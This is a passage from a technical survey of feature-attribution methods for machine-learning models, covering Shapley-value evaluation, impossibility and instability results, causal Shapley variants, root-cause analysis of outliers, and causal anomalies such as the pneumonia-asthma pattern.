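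| Order of deletion | Test with marginal removal | Test with conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, high debt, recent move | 33.3 | 45 |
| High debt, late payments, recent move | 35 | 40 |

Each ranking scores best on the deletion test that removes inputs the same way its explanation did, so a deletion test can't show which removal method is right.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 2026) used a version that measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as inputs are removed. They compared eight kinds of Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in missing inputs. Filling them in with zeros gave the best average result on the deletion test. The method that did best on the insertion test took replacement values only from cases with scores in a chosen range, and it was among the three worst on the deletion test. Sarpong and Commey also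 report that studies using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

### Models with known answers

Researchers can also test a method on a model whose workings they know, such as the invented score. They use this approach to test explanations of credit decisions and to see whether a method can find a shortcut hidden in a model.

It is hard to decide what the right attribution is. In the dispute over marginal and conditional removal, each side measured errors against a standard that its own method met by definition. A model trained on data from a known formula also may not have learned that formula. An explanation can then be faithful to the model, as in the experiment by Ewald and colleagues with two irrelevant inputs, but look wrong to a researcher who compares it with the formula.

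Known models also tend to be simple. All the methods that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, but this is little evidence of how they perform on a neural network. A developer can build a scoring model that misleads explanation tools with almost no change to its scores, so a method that works on ordinary models may fail on one built this way.

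### What a credit says about changing an input

Raising an input that has a positive credit can fail to raise the score, and an input with zero credit can still affect the score, although people often assume otherwise. Suppose debt is a model's only input, and a borrower who owes $50,000 scores 40. The table compares this borrower with someone who has no debt, under three possible models.

| Model | Score with no debt | Score at $45,000 | Score at $50,000 | Credit to debt | Effect of repaying $5,000 |
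|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 37 | 40 | +30 | −3 |
| B | 10 | 43 | 40 | +30 | +3 |
| C | 70 | 37 | 40 | −30 | −3 |

Debt gets the same credit in models A and B, but repaying $5,000 lowers the score under A and raises it under B. The repayment has the same effect under A and C, even though debt gets opposite credits in those two models. The credit depends on the score at a distant baseline, while the borrower wants to know the effect of a small change.

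Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this result for attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness, also called efficiency, requires the credits to add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. Linearity, as they define it, requires that when a model adds up separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

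The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that interests the user. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple sloping lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this requirement, but linear models don't. Boosted trees produce steps instead of slopes, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them, although a model made of steps could produce every figure in the table.

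Suppose a user tries to tell from the credit whether the score rises or falls with the input near this case. Let a be the probability of recognising a rising model, and b the probability of recognising a falling one, each measured on the model where the user does worst. The theorem says that

a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the credit offers no guaranteed advantage over guessing. The proof constructs a rising model and a falling model in which the input gets exactly the same credit, as in A and B. The same argument works for any other pair of patterns of local behaviour, such as a score that responds to the input and one that stays flat.

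The theorem shows that Shapley values can fail to answer the user's question even though they satisfy both of its conditions. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions.

This is a worst-case result, and real models might be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simple slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

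A Shapley value near zero can mean that an input has no effect, but it can also be the average of effects in opposite directions. Overlooking the second possibility can affect important decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a trial's survival result.

Running the model on changed inputs is more reliable. To find out whether repaying $5,000 would lower the score, the analyst can enter a debt of $45,000 instead of $50,000 and run the model again. To check whether an input matters anywhere within a range, the analyst can try random values from that range. If there is a known limit on how fast the score can change, enough runs will detect any effect above a chosen size with a probability as close to 1 as the analyst wants, and without false alarms.

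Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten inputs that can each change by 5%. About 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting whether the output can change by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so this approach works best for narrow questions. In boosted trees, the score jumps at thresholds, so there is no limit on how fast it can change. But if only one input varies, the analyst can list its thresholds and test one value in each interval between them.

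### Inputs in the wrong order

Shapley values can also rank inputs in an order that seems plainly wrong. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs. If the first is yes, the score is always 1. If the first is no, the score is 1.5 when the second is yes and −0.5 when the second is no.

Someone who answers yes to both questions scores 1, and the first answer alone guarantees that score. Yet the Shapley values are zero for the first input and 0.25 for the second. The average score is 0.75, so revealing the first answer before the second raises the expected score by 0.25, to 1. If the analyst reveals the second answer first, the expected score rises to 1.25, and the first answer then lowers it by 0.25, which cancels the increase it produced in the other order.

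Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a rule with four yes-or-no inputs. The result is 1 if the first input is no and exactly one of the other three is yes, and 0 otherwise. If all four inputs are no, the result is 0, and the last three alone guarantee it. Marques-Silva and Huang call an input irrelevant if it doesn't belong to any minimal set of inputs that guarantees the result. The first input is therefore irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 0.17, while the others get −0.12 each. It gets so much credit because a yes would rule out a result of 1, so learning that it is no doubles the average result from 3/16 to 3/8.

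Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 rules that have four yes-or-no inputs and don't always give the same result. In 61.7% of the rules, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at least one case. In 1.9%, an irrelevant input ranked first in at least one case. These percentages make the problem look more common than it is, because each rule has 16 cases and one is enough for the rule to count. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one 105,184 times in about 1.05 million cases, so this affected at most 10% of them, and an irrelevant input ranked first in at most 0.2%. Many of the rules are also unlike anything a lender would use. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for rules with any number of inputs.

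Létoffé and colleagues and *The Explanation Game* (2025) trace the problem to the value that analysts assign to each group of known inputs, not to Shapley's formula itself. That value depends on how analysts treat the missing inputs, and it is usually an average score. Both sources propose a logic-based value instead, which is 1 if the known inputs guarantee the result and 0 if they don't. In the two-input example, the first input then gets all the credit. In the four-input example, the last three inputs get a third each, and the first gets nothing.

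For the applicant who scores 60, with a cutoff at 50, this method gives late payments and high debt half the credit each and a recent move none. This explains well why the lender refused the applicant, but it no longer shows that late payments add more points than high debt. The method also treats every combination of answers as possible, including ones that no real applicant has. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that its proposed replacements are at least as hard to compute as ordinary Shapley values. Ordinary Shapley values show how each answer changes the expected score, but these examples are a good reason not to use them to decide which answers settled the result.

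### Retraining the model

An explanation that is faithful to one model may change when the lender trains the model again. Training often involves chance, such as a random choice of cases for each tree. Suppose the lender has two identical records of late payments, A and B. One training run may produce a model that uses only A, and the next may produce one that uses only B. Both models give each applicant the same score, but with marginal removal, A ranks above B in the first model and below it in the second.

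Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can avoid this problem without giving something up. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one input above another whenever the model gives the first more credit.
- It is stable if it is the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it has no ties, which is unrelated to the completeness in Bilodeau's theorem.

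The proof concerns two collinear (strongly correlated) inputs, A and B, and assumes that some trained models rank A above B while others rank B above A. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say A above B. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for every model, so it is unfaithful to the models that rank B higher. Therefore, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

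Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof by computer. The proof takes only a few lines once the assumption is in place, so the practical question is how often retraining reverses the order of two inputs. For frequent reversals, the inputs must be similarly important as well as strongly correlated. In a breast cancer dataset, a perimeter measurement and an area measurement with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. In loan data from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

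To estimate how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated inputs, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which input mattered more. They found 52 unstable datasets, or 68%. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more. Some difference is expected because datasets with more inputs have more pairs that could swap. The survey counted swaps between any two correlated inputs, including minor ones, although Caraker and colleagues write in the introduction that the most important input changes in 68% of datasets.

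Some instability comes from the explanation software. Caraker and colleagues ran KernelSHAP repeatedly on a single neural network trained on the breast cancer data, using a different set of 50 reference cases each time. About 11% of all pairs of inputs were unstable, and using 200 reference cases reduced this to 4%. When they retrained the network, 87% of pairs were unstable, which more sampling cannot fix.

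Turning off the random choices in training doesn't solve this either. Boosted trees then give the same ranking every time they are trained on the same data, but when Caraker and colleagues trained them on different samples of the cases, many pairs of inputs still swapped places.

The paper's remedy is to train the model many times, calculate each input's average absolute Shapley value in every version, and average the results. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced swaps between correlated inputs from 18.7% to 3.7%. Ranking similarly important inputs consistently takes many more models. The order of the perimeter and area measurements still changed 29.8% of the time with averages over 25 models. The reported rate of zero with 50 models means little, because there were only 50 models to draw from. The paper's formula suggests that reducing the rate to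 5% would take about 120 models.

Averaging loses completeness, because it has to report inputs as tied when they are too close to separate. It also loses faithfulness to the model in use. Suppose records A and B both show late payments, and half of the retrained models use A while the other half use B. In each model, the record it uses has an average absolute Shapley value of 15 points, the other record has zero, and high debt has 10. Averaging over the models gives each record 7.5 points and high debt 10, so high debt ranks first even though every model relies more on late payments.

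Caraker and colleagues recommend also reporting a total for each group of correlated inputs, which would rank late payments first again, with 15 points. Conditional removal avoids the instability in this example because both models would give the two records equal credit, but the result is also a tie. If a lender has to explain one model's decision, the average can serve as a warning about which rankings are arbitrary, but it can't replace an explanation of that model.

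### Whether people decide better

A faithful and stable explanation may still not help the person who reads it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Reviewers saw the model's score and, in most cases, a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest Shapley values, along with short written reasons. The software randomly varied which of the eight kinds of Shapley value they saw, and the remaining cases had no explanation, for comparison. Reviewers decided whether each case was a risk, rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear.

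None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 24% lower to 19% higher than with no explanation, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. No version reduced the typical review time either.

Conditional removal raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation, and two other versions raised them by about 50%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Reviewers who are more confident but no more accurate may be less likely to question a wrong score. The study took place in controlled conditions, so it can't show whether analysts would learn to use the explanations better over months of work.

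The standard tests of explanations also failed to predict what reviewers would find helpful. Better results on deletion and insertion tests were not associated with higher ratings for clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few inputs, which designers often assume are easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence. Filling missing inputs with zeros gave the best deletion result of the eight, but reviewers were least likely to call those explanations clear.

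## Attribution with a causal diagram

Marginal removal shows how the score responds when someone changes an answer in the file. An applicant may instead want to know what the score would have been if a fact in their life had been different. In the invented example, changing only the answer about a recent move never changes the score. But if the move disrupted the applicant's payments, not moving would also have changed the answer about late payments, and therefore the score.

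*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) gives an example in which both questions arise for the same kind of model, one that uses one input and ignores another associated with it. In a court, the model might use past offences and ignore race, and a defendant wants to know whether the program itself uses race. In a hospital, it might use a high heart rate and ignore obesity. The patient has good reason to want obesity in the explanation, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and therefore the predicted risk of a heart attack.

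### Diagrams and interventions

To work out how a change in the applicant's life would affect the score, an analyst has to know which inputs affect which others. A causal diagram records this with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Most methods don't allow loops, so no quantity can be its own cause.

Judea Pearl writes do(M = 1) for an intervention that sets M to 1. The intervention removes the arrows leading into M from the diagram, because M's usual causes no longer determine it, and keeps the arrows leading out. Setting M can therefore change its effects but not its causes.

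Suppose again that everyone who has moved recently has late payments, and nobody else does. At least three diagrams fit these records. Moving may cause late payments, perhaps because bills go to the old address. Late payments may cause moving, because landlords evict tenants who fall behind. Or a third factor, such as losing a job, may cause both. If someone made a randomly chosen applicant move, the applicant would certainly have late payments under the first diagram, but the chance would still be 50% under the other two.

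In the first diagram, moving affects the score only indirectly, through late payments, which affect it directly.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep Shapley's formula but change the value of each group of known inputs. The value is now the expected score after an intervention in the world that gives those inputs the applicant's values:

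v(S) = E[score | do(inputs in S = the applicant's values)]

For the applicant who scores 60, the diagrams give different values of v only for groups that contain the move but not late payments. If moving causes late payments, v is 45 for the move alone and 60 for the move with high debt. If it doesn't, these values are 30 and 40, because making someone move wouldn't affect their payments.

| Diagram | Late payments | Recent move | High debt |
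|---|---|---|---|
| Moving causes late payments | 8.33 | 8.33 | 13.33 |
| Late payments cause moving | 17.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| A third factor causes both | 17.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

The first row matches conditional removal, and the other two match marginal removal. Every row has the same formula, applicant and records, so no analysis of them could show which row is right.

Heskes and colleagues also split each credit into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the expected score when the input takes the applicant's value and the remaining unknown inputs keep their previous distribution. The indirect part comes from the change in that distribution. In the first row, the 8.33 points for the move are all indirect, and the 8.33 points for late payments are all direct.

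A causal Shapley value is still an average over orders, and it doesn't predict the result of one particular change. Under the first diagram, an applicant with high debt who had never moved would have no late payments and would score 20 instead of 60. The move therefore adds 40 points, although its credit is 8.33. The values also explain only the score. If a model has learned something false about causes, such as that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, an accurate diagram of its inputs won't fix that error.

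Heskes and colleagues tried causal Shapley values on boosted trees that predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared a day in October with one in December. Both were about 13°C, and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. Marginal Shapley values gave similar explanations for both days, with most of the credit going to temperature. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, which affects temperature, so the two explanations differed. That seems closer to how a person would explain the predictions, since 13°C is cool for October and mild for December, but Heskes and colleagues didn't test this with users.

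### Putting causes first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use causal knowledge differently. They keep conditional removal but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom, under which two equally informative inputs get equal credit. They argue that if one input fully determines another, the cause may deserve all the credit.

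If moving causes late payments, three of the six orders remain. The move then gets 16.67 points, late payments get zero and high debt gets 13.33. If late payments cause moving, late payments get 16.67 and the move gets zero. If a third factor causes both, neither has to come first, so all six orders remain and the move and late payments get 8.33 each. This result is hard to defend as a causal explanation, because moving has no effect on the score in that diagram. Heskes and colleagues make the same criticism of the method.

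The method can nevertheless show influence that ordinary Shapley values spread over many inputs. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the eight other inputs, such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex helped predict several later inputs, and the asymmetric method credited it with that information.

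An analyst can also reverse the rule and put effects before causes, so that a cause gets credit only for what it adds once its effects are known. Frye and colleagues use a variant to test for discrimination when a characteristic such as gender is allowed to affect a decision only through certain accepted factors.

Asymmetric Shapley values can change when the diagram includes an arrow that has no causal effect. In the exclusive-or rule for online orders, the billing and delivery countries are independent, and each gets 0.25 for a flagged order. If the analyst states that the billing country comes first, its credit falls to zero and the delivery country's rises to 0.5, even though neither country affects the other. Causal Shapley values, which are symmetric, stay at 0.25 each. Heskes and colleagues therefore consider them safer when the diagram may be wrong, but accept that putting causes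 first can suit events with a clear order in time.

### Crediting the arrows

Under both methods, when one input gets more credit, others on the same causal path get less. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids this by crediting the diagram's arrows instead of the inputs. The program starts from a reference case and passes the applicant's values along one path at a time until they reach the score. It credits any change in the score to every arrow on that path, then averages the results over the possible orders of the paths.

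Suppose moving causes late payments, and the analyst averages over reference cases drawn from the population. The arrows from the move to late payments and from late payments to the score each get 17.5 points, and the arrow from high debt to the score gets 12.5. The two 17.5s are the same points at successive stages, so adding them would count those points twice. The diagram shows that the score responds to late payments and that the move caused them.

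Wang and colleagues applied several methods to a survival model trained on data from 9,932 people in an American nutrition survey. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old, marginal removal gave age a credit of 0.10 towards the risk of death, and asymmetric Shapley values gave it 0.16. Conditional removal gave it −0.26, as if being older reduced the risk. The person's magnesium level was typical of someone older than 40, so revealing magnesium first raised the expected age, and revealing the true age then lowered the predicted risk.

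In a test with linear models, Shapley Flow recovered every direct and indirect effect without error, while each of the other methods got at least one kind wrong. But Shapley Flow used the same diagram that the researchers used to calculate the right answers, so the test couldn't show what happens when the diagram is wrong. The researchers drew the nutrition diagram themselves and describe it as an oversimplification.

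### When the diagram is uncertain

All these methods rely on a causal diagram, which analysts rarely know. Frye and colleagues note that datasets often contain hundreds or thousands of inputs, and Heskes and colleagues call access to a complete causal model "hardly realistic". Even with a complete diagram, unmeasured common causes can make it impossible to calculate the effect of an intervention from the available data.

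A partial order is often enough to begin with. In the bicycle example, Heskes and colleagues assumed only that the long-term trend came first, then the season, then the weather, without deciding how temperature, humidity and wind affect one another. The analyst also has to say whether the inputs within each unordered group are associated because of a shared outside cause or because they affect each other. Setting one input changes the others in its group only if they affect each other. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, calculates asymmetric and causal Shapley values from this information.

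Wang and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that other methods also make causal assumptions but don't state them. Marginal removal gives the same credits as a diagram in which no input affects another. Rozenfeld (2024) shows in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that when two inputs are associated, conditional removal gives each input the average of its credits from two diagrams with opposite arrows. For the invented applicant, asymmetric values give the move 16.67 points if moving causes late payments and zero if late payments cause moving. The average, 8.33, is the move's credit under conditional removal. Rozenfeld concludes that analysts should avoid conditional removal because it treats correlation as causation.

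The reply is convincing to anyone who reads the credits as effects in the world. It's less convincing to someone who uses marginal removal only to study the program, since that requires no assumptions about how the facts in an applicant's life affect each other. Conditional removal also isn't a mistake if the purpose is to estimate the score from partial information. And a guessed diagram can still be wrong, even though other methods rely on hidden assumptions.

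An analyst who needs a causal answer can calculate the credits under every plausible diagram and report the range. For the invented applicant in the table above, high debt gets between 12.5 and 13.33 points, so its credit hardly depends on the diagram. The credit for the move ranges from zero to 8.33 points. More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range, but evidence about why people moved could.

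### Tracing an unusual outcome to its source

Causal diagrams can also help find where something went wrong. Suppose a quantity goes through three steps, and each value is the previous one plus a random disturbance. The disturbances are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. One day the values are 1, 9 and 10. The final value is far outside its usual range, but taking the differences gives disturbances of 1, 8 and 1, so the second step failed, not the third.

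*Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) extends this reasoning to any diagram without loops. The method needs the diagram, an equation for how each variable depends on its causes and its own disturbance, and a way to recover the disturbances from the observed values. It then compares what happened with what would probably have happened if some steps had behaved normally.

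To measure how unusual a value is, they use the outlier score

S(x) = −log P(τ(X) ≥ τ(x))

τ is any measure of extremeness, such as the number of standard deviations from the mean, and P is the probability, under normal conditions, of a value at least as extreme as x. The logarithm is natural, so a value with P = 0.001 scores 6.9. Because the score depends only on this probability, scores are comparable across variables with different units.

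In the example, the final value has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73, so a value of 10 is 5.8 standard deviations from the mean. The table gives its outlier score when some disturbances keep their observed values and the others are drawn at random.

| Disturbances kept | Chance of a final value at least as extreme as 10 | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 18.7 |
| First only, or third only | 9.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 23.0 |
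| Second only | 0.079 | 2.5 |
| First and third | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 35.0 |
| Second and one other | 0.159 | 1.8 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

Fixing the second disturbance alone makes the outcome fairly ordinary. Shapley's formula divides the 18.7 among the three steps by averaging over the orders in which their disturbances can be fixed. The second step gets 24.1, and the other two get −2.7 each. These two credits are negative because fixing either step's disturbance at 1 rules out larger values that would have made a total of 10 more likely.

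These contributions measure how much each disturbance's departure from normal helps to explain a rare event. Budhathoki and colleagues warn that the contributions don't measure how sensitive the outcome is to each disturbance. Suppose an outcome is the sum of ten times one disturbance and a second disturbance, and both disturbances are two standard deviations above their means. If the outlier score counts only high values as extreme, the two get equal credit because their departures are equally rare, even though the outcome is ten times as sensitive to the first.

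The simpler approach of blaming the most unusual variable can fail, as *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) shows. Suppose a cause has a value of 2, and its effect is that value plus a disturbance of 1, giving 3. If the cause and the disturbance each have a standard deviation of 1, the effect is 2.1 standard deviations from its mean. This makes it slightly more unusual than the cause, although the cause contributed more than the disturbance. A large jump in outlier score from cause to effect is a better clue, because if a cause scores at least c, the chance that its effect scores at least c + 5 is no more than e⁻⁵, or 0.7%.

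### How well the tracing works

In an invented example from Budhathoki and colleagues, a shopping website responds very slowly to one customer. The web service depends on shipping, buying and database services, and all four services are slow for that customer. The method attributes 58% of the web service's outlier score to the web service itself, 40% to the database and 1% each to shipping and buying. An engineer could then check two services instead of four.

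For a larger test, Budhathoki and colleagues generated 1,000 random diagrams with linear equations and introduced between one and five faults at a time, producing 10,000 cases. On average, their method ranked the true sources better than a ranking by standard deviations from the mean. They then deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the arrows before fitting the equations. Their method's rankings got worse but were still at least as good as the simpler ranking. They caution against generalising from this, because they tested only missing arrows, and equations of completely the wrong form could do more damage.

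They also studied river flows in England, using 3,267 daily measurements from a station just below the point where three rivers meet and from one station on each river. The method traced four unusually high flows in March 2019 almost entirely to high flows upstream. Rain affects all the rivers at once, which would have biased equations fitted to the data. The researchers instead assumed that water passing the upstream stations also reaches the one below. That assumption makes the result plausible but not very surprising.

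### Finding the source with less information

*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues, 2024) identifies three practical problems with the 2022 method. The method needs equations as well as a diagram, it relies on those equations for extreme values, where there is little data, and its Shapley values take a lot of computation. The paper proposes simpler methods for outliers with a single source.

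Smooth Traversal needs only the diagram and each variable's outlier score. It picks the variable whose score most exceeds the highest score among its direct causes. In the three-step example, the scores are 1.1, 22.3 and 18.7, so it picks the second step. Score Ordering needs no diagram. It picks the variable with the highest score, which is also the second step. But an analyst who estimates the scores by counting past cases can't get a score above 6.9 from 1,000 cases. The second and third steps would then tie, and only the diagram would show that the second step comes before the third.

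Okati and colleagues tested the methods on simulated systems of 50 variables, with one disturbance shifted by two to three standard deviations. Smooth Traversal, the 2022 method and an older method that traces unusual values back through the diagram were among the most successful. Score Ordering found the source less often, though it improved as the disturbance grew.

*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2025) shows that if the equations are linear, the source can often be found without a diagram, even in systems with loops. The method multiplies the unusual values by the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how the variables vary together under normal conditions. If the disturbance is large enough, only the source and its direct causes still stand out. For the values 1, 9 and 10, the result is −7, 7 and 1, compared with normal standard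 deviations of 1.4, 1.4 and 1. The first two steps stand out, but the first is ruled out because its own value was ordinary, which leaves the second. In a system with loops, direct causes that the source itself affects may also remain as candidates.

Other researchers consider more kinds of faults. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) allows the link between two variables to change, as well as the variables themselves. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) distinguish a real change from a recording error, using a diagram that is either known or learned from data.

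Later steps can help distinguish a real change from a recording error. In the sequence 1, 9, 10, the third value follows normally from the second, so the 9 was probably real. If the values were 1, 9 and 2, the disturbances would be 1, 8 and −7. Two large failures would have to almost cancel out, whereas a single recording error at the second step would explain all three values. Suhr and colleagues assume that faults are rare and independent, so their method treats the single error as more likely. If the values were 1, 2 and 10, the method couldn't distinguish a real change from a recording error, because no later step depends on the 10.

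## Causal anomalies in what a model has learned

A causal anomaly is an effect in a model whose sign, size or shape contradicts what people know about causes. For example, a model might lower a patient's predicted risk of death because the patient has an illness that doctors know to be dangerous. Such a model has usually learned a real pattern in its data, but the pattern comes from how people treated, selected or recorded the cases. A faithful attribution will also show the anomaly, because it describes the model's behavior rather than the effects of the disease.

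### The pneumonia study

Caruana and colleagues describe a large American project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

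The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but according to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals probably admitted patients with asthma immediately, possibly to intensive care, and people with asthma probably notice breathing problems sooner. The 2015 paper states the intensive-care explanation as fact, but in Caruana's account it was the doctors' informed guess.

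The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew how to correct for asthma but couldn't tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

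Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and had 46 inputs, including age, blood tests and X-ray findings. They trained several models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model with one curve per input | 0.854 |
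| Additive model with 10 pairs of inputs as well | 0.858 |

The readable additive models were at least as accurate as the others, though the differences were small. The best model has 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to look at every one. Asthma again lowers the predicted risk. So do chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which researchers in the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care.

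Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the pneumonia data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. After adjusting for the other inputs, they found that the odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. These anomalies did not depend on the type of model.

A surprising term isn't always an anomaly. In the heat map for age and cancer, risk rises with age for patients without cancer, but for those with cancer it is highest among the youngest adults. Caruana and colleagues think this probably reflects a real difference between childhood and adult cancers.

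### Why the records can't show the true effect

Treatment can reverse the apparent effect of an illness. Suppose that, under ordinary care, pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and 20% of patients with it. Intensive care cuts a patient's risk of death to a quarter of what it would be under ordinary care, and hospitals give it to everyone with asthma and nobody else. Hospital records would then show a death rate of 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest, so asthma would appear to halve the risk of death even though it doubles the risk under equal care.

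A model trained on these records gives patients with asthma a score of 5%. The average is 9.5%, so asthma's attribution is −4.5 percentage points. This correctly describes the model, but to find the effect of asthma under ordinary care, an analyst would have to know which of the following situations produced the records.

| True effect of asthma under ordinary care | Risk with asthma under ordinary care | Effect of intensive care | Deaths in the records |
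|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the risk | 20% | Cuts the risk to a quarter | 5% |
| None | 10% | Halves the risk | 5% |
| Halves the risk | 5% | None | 5% |

All three situations produce identical records, and therefore the same model and attributions. An analyst cannot tell which situation holds from any calculation on the model or its attributions.

Adding the type of care as an input doesn't help, because type of care always matches asthma status and a model could attribute the lower risk to either one. A causal diagram isn't enough either, because the records contain nobody with asthma who received ordinary care. In these hospitals, an intervention that gave someone asthma would also send them to intensive care, so even a causal Shapley value would show asthma lowering the risk.

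The records lack overlap, meaning that no similar patients received different care. Suppose instead that intensive care is sometimes full, and 100 of the 1,000 patients with asthma receive ordinary care. Of these 100, 20 die, as do 45 of the other 900. If the records include the type of care, an analyst can compare the 20% death rate under ordinary care with the 10% rate for patients without asthma and find the true effect of asthma. If they don't, the model is trained on data showing only 65 deaths among 1,000 patients with asthma, and asthma still appears to lower the risk.

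The reason for the difference in care also matters. When a ward is full, patients miss intensive care almost at random. If doctors had instead kept out the mildest cases, fewer than 20 of the 100 would have died, and the comparison would have understated the danger of asthma.

### Other sources of anomalies

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number, and this can make the risk of death fall as the measurement gets worse. Lengerich and colleagues found an example in intensive-care records from one hospital. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so higher levels should mean a higher risk of death. In the most recent records, however, the risk was highest at 3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre and fell sharply above that. The use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and again at 6, which suggests that dialysis explains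 the fall. If so, some patients below the threshold might benefit from earlier treatment, but Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective studies could establish this.

They also automated the search for such patterns. One test looks for sudden jumps by comparing how well the learned jump fits the data with how well a straight slope would. The other looks for a peak, where the risk rises and then falls. It ignores valleys, because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle. Not every jump comes from a policy. In the pneumonia model, the risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, but the second may be an artefact, since the estimates are less certain at that age.

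Codes for missing values can produce even stranger curves. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and nobody had one between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered zero whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. If a doctor entered a true rate of 80, the model would have no data to support its answer. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) describes a similar problem with a consciousness scale that runs from 3 for a patient in a coma to 15 for the best result. Staff can't score a heavily sedated patient properly, but some enter 3 and others 15, so the same situation can be recorded as the worst result or the best.

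Selection causes anomalies when the reason a case is in the data is related to the outcome. Caruana and colleagues also built a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It gives newborns a lower risk than slightly older infants, partly because hospitals keep newborns who seem likely to need more care. The low risk applies to babies whom doctors have already judged healthy enough to leave.

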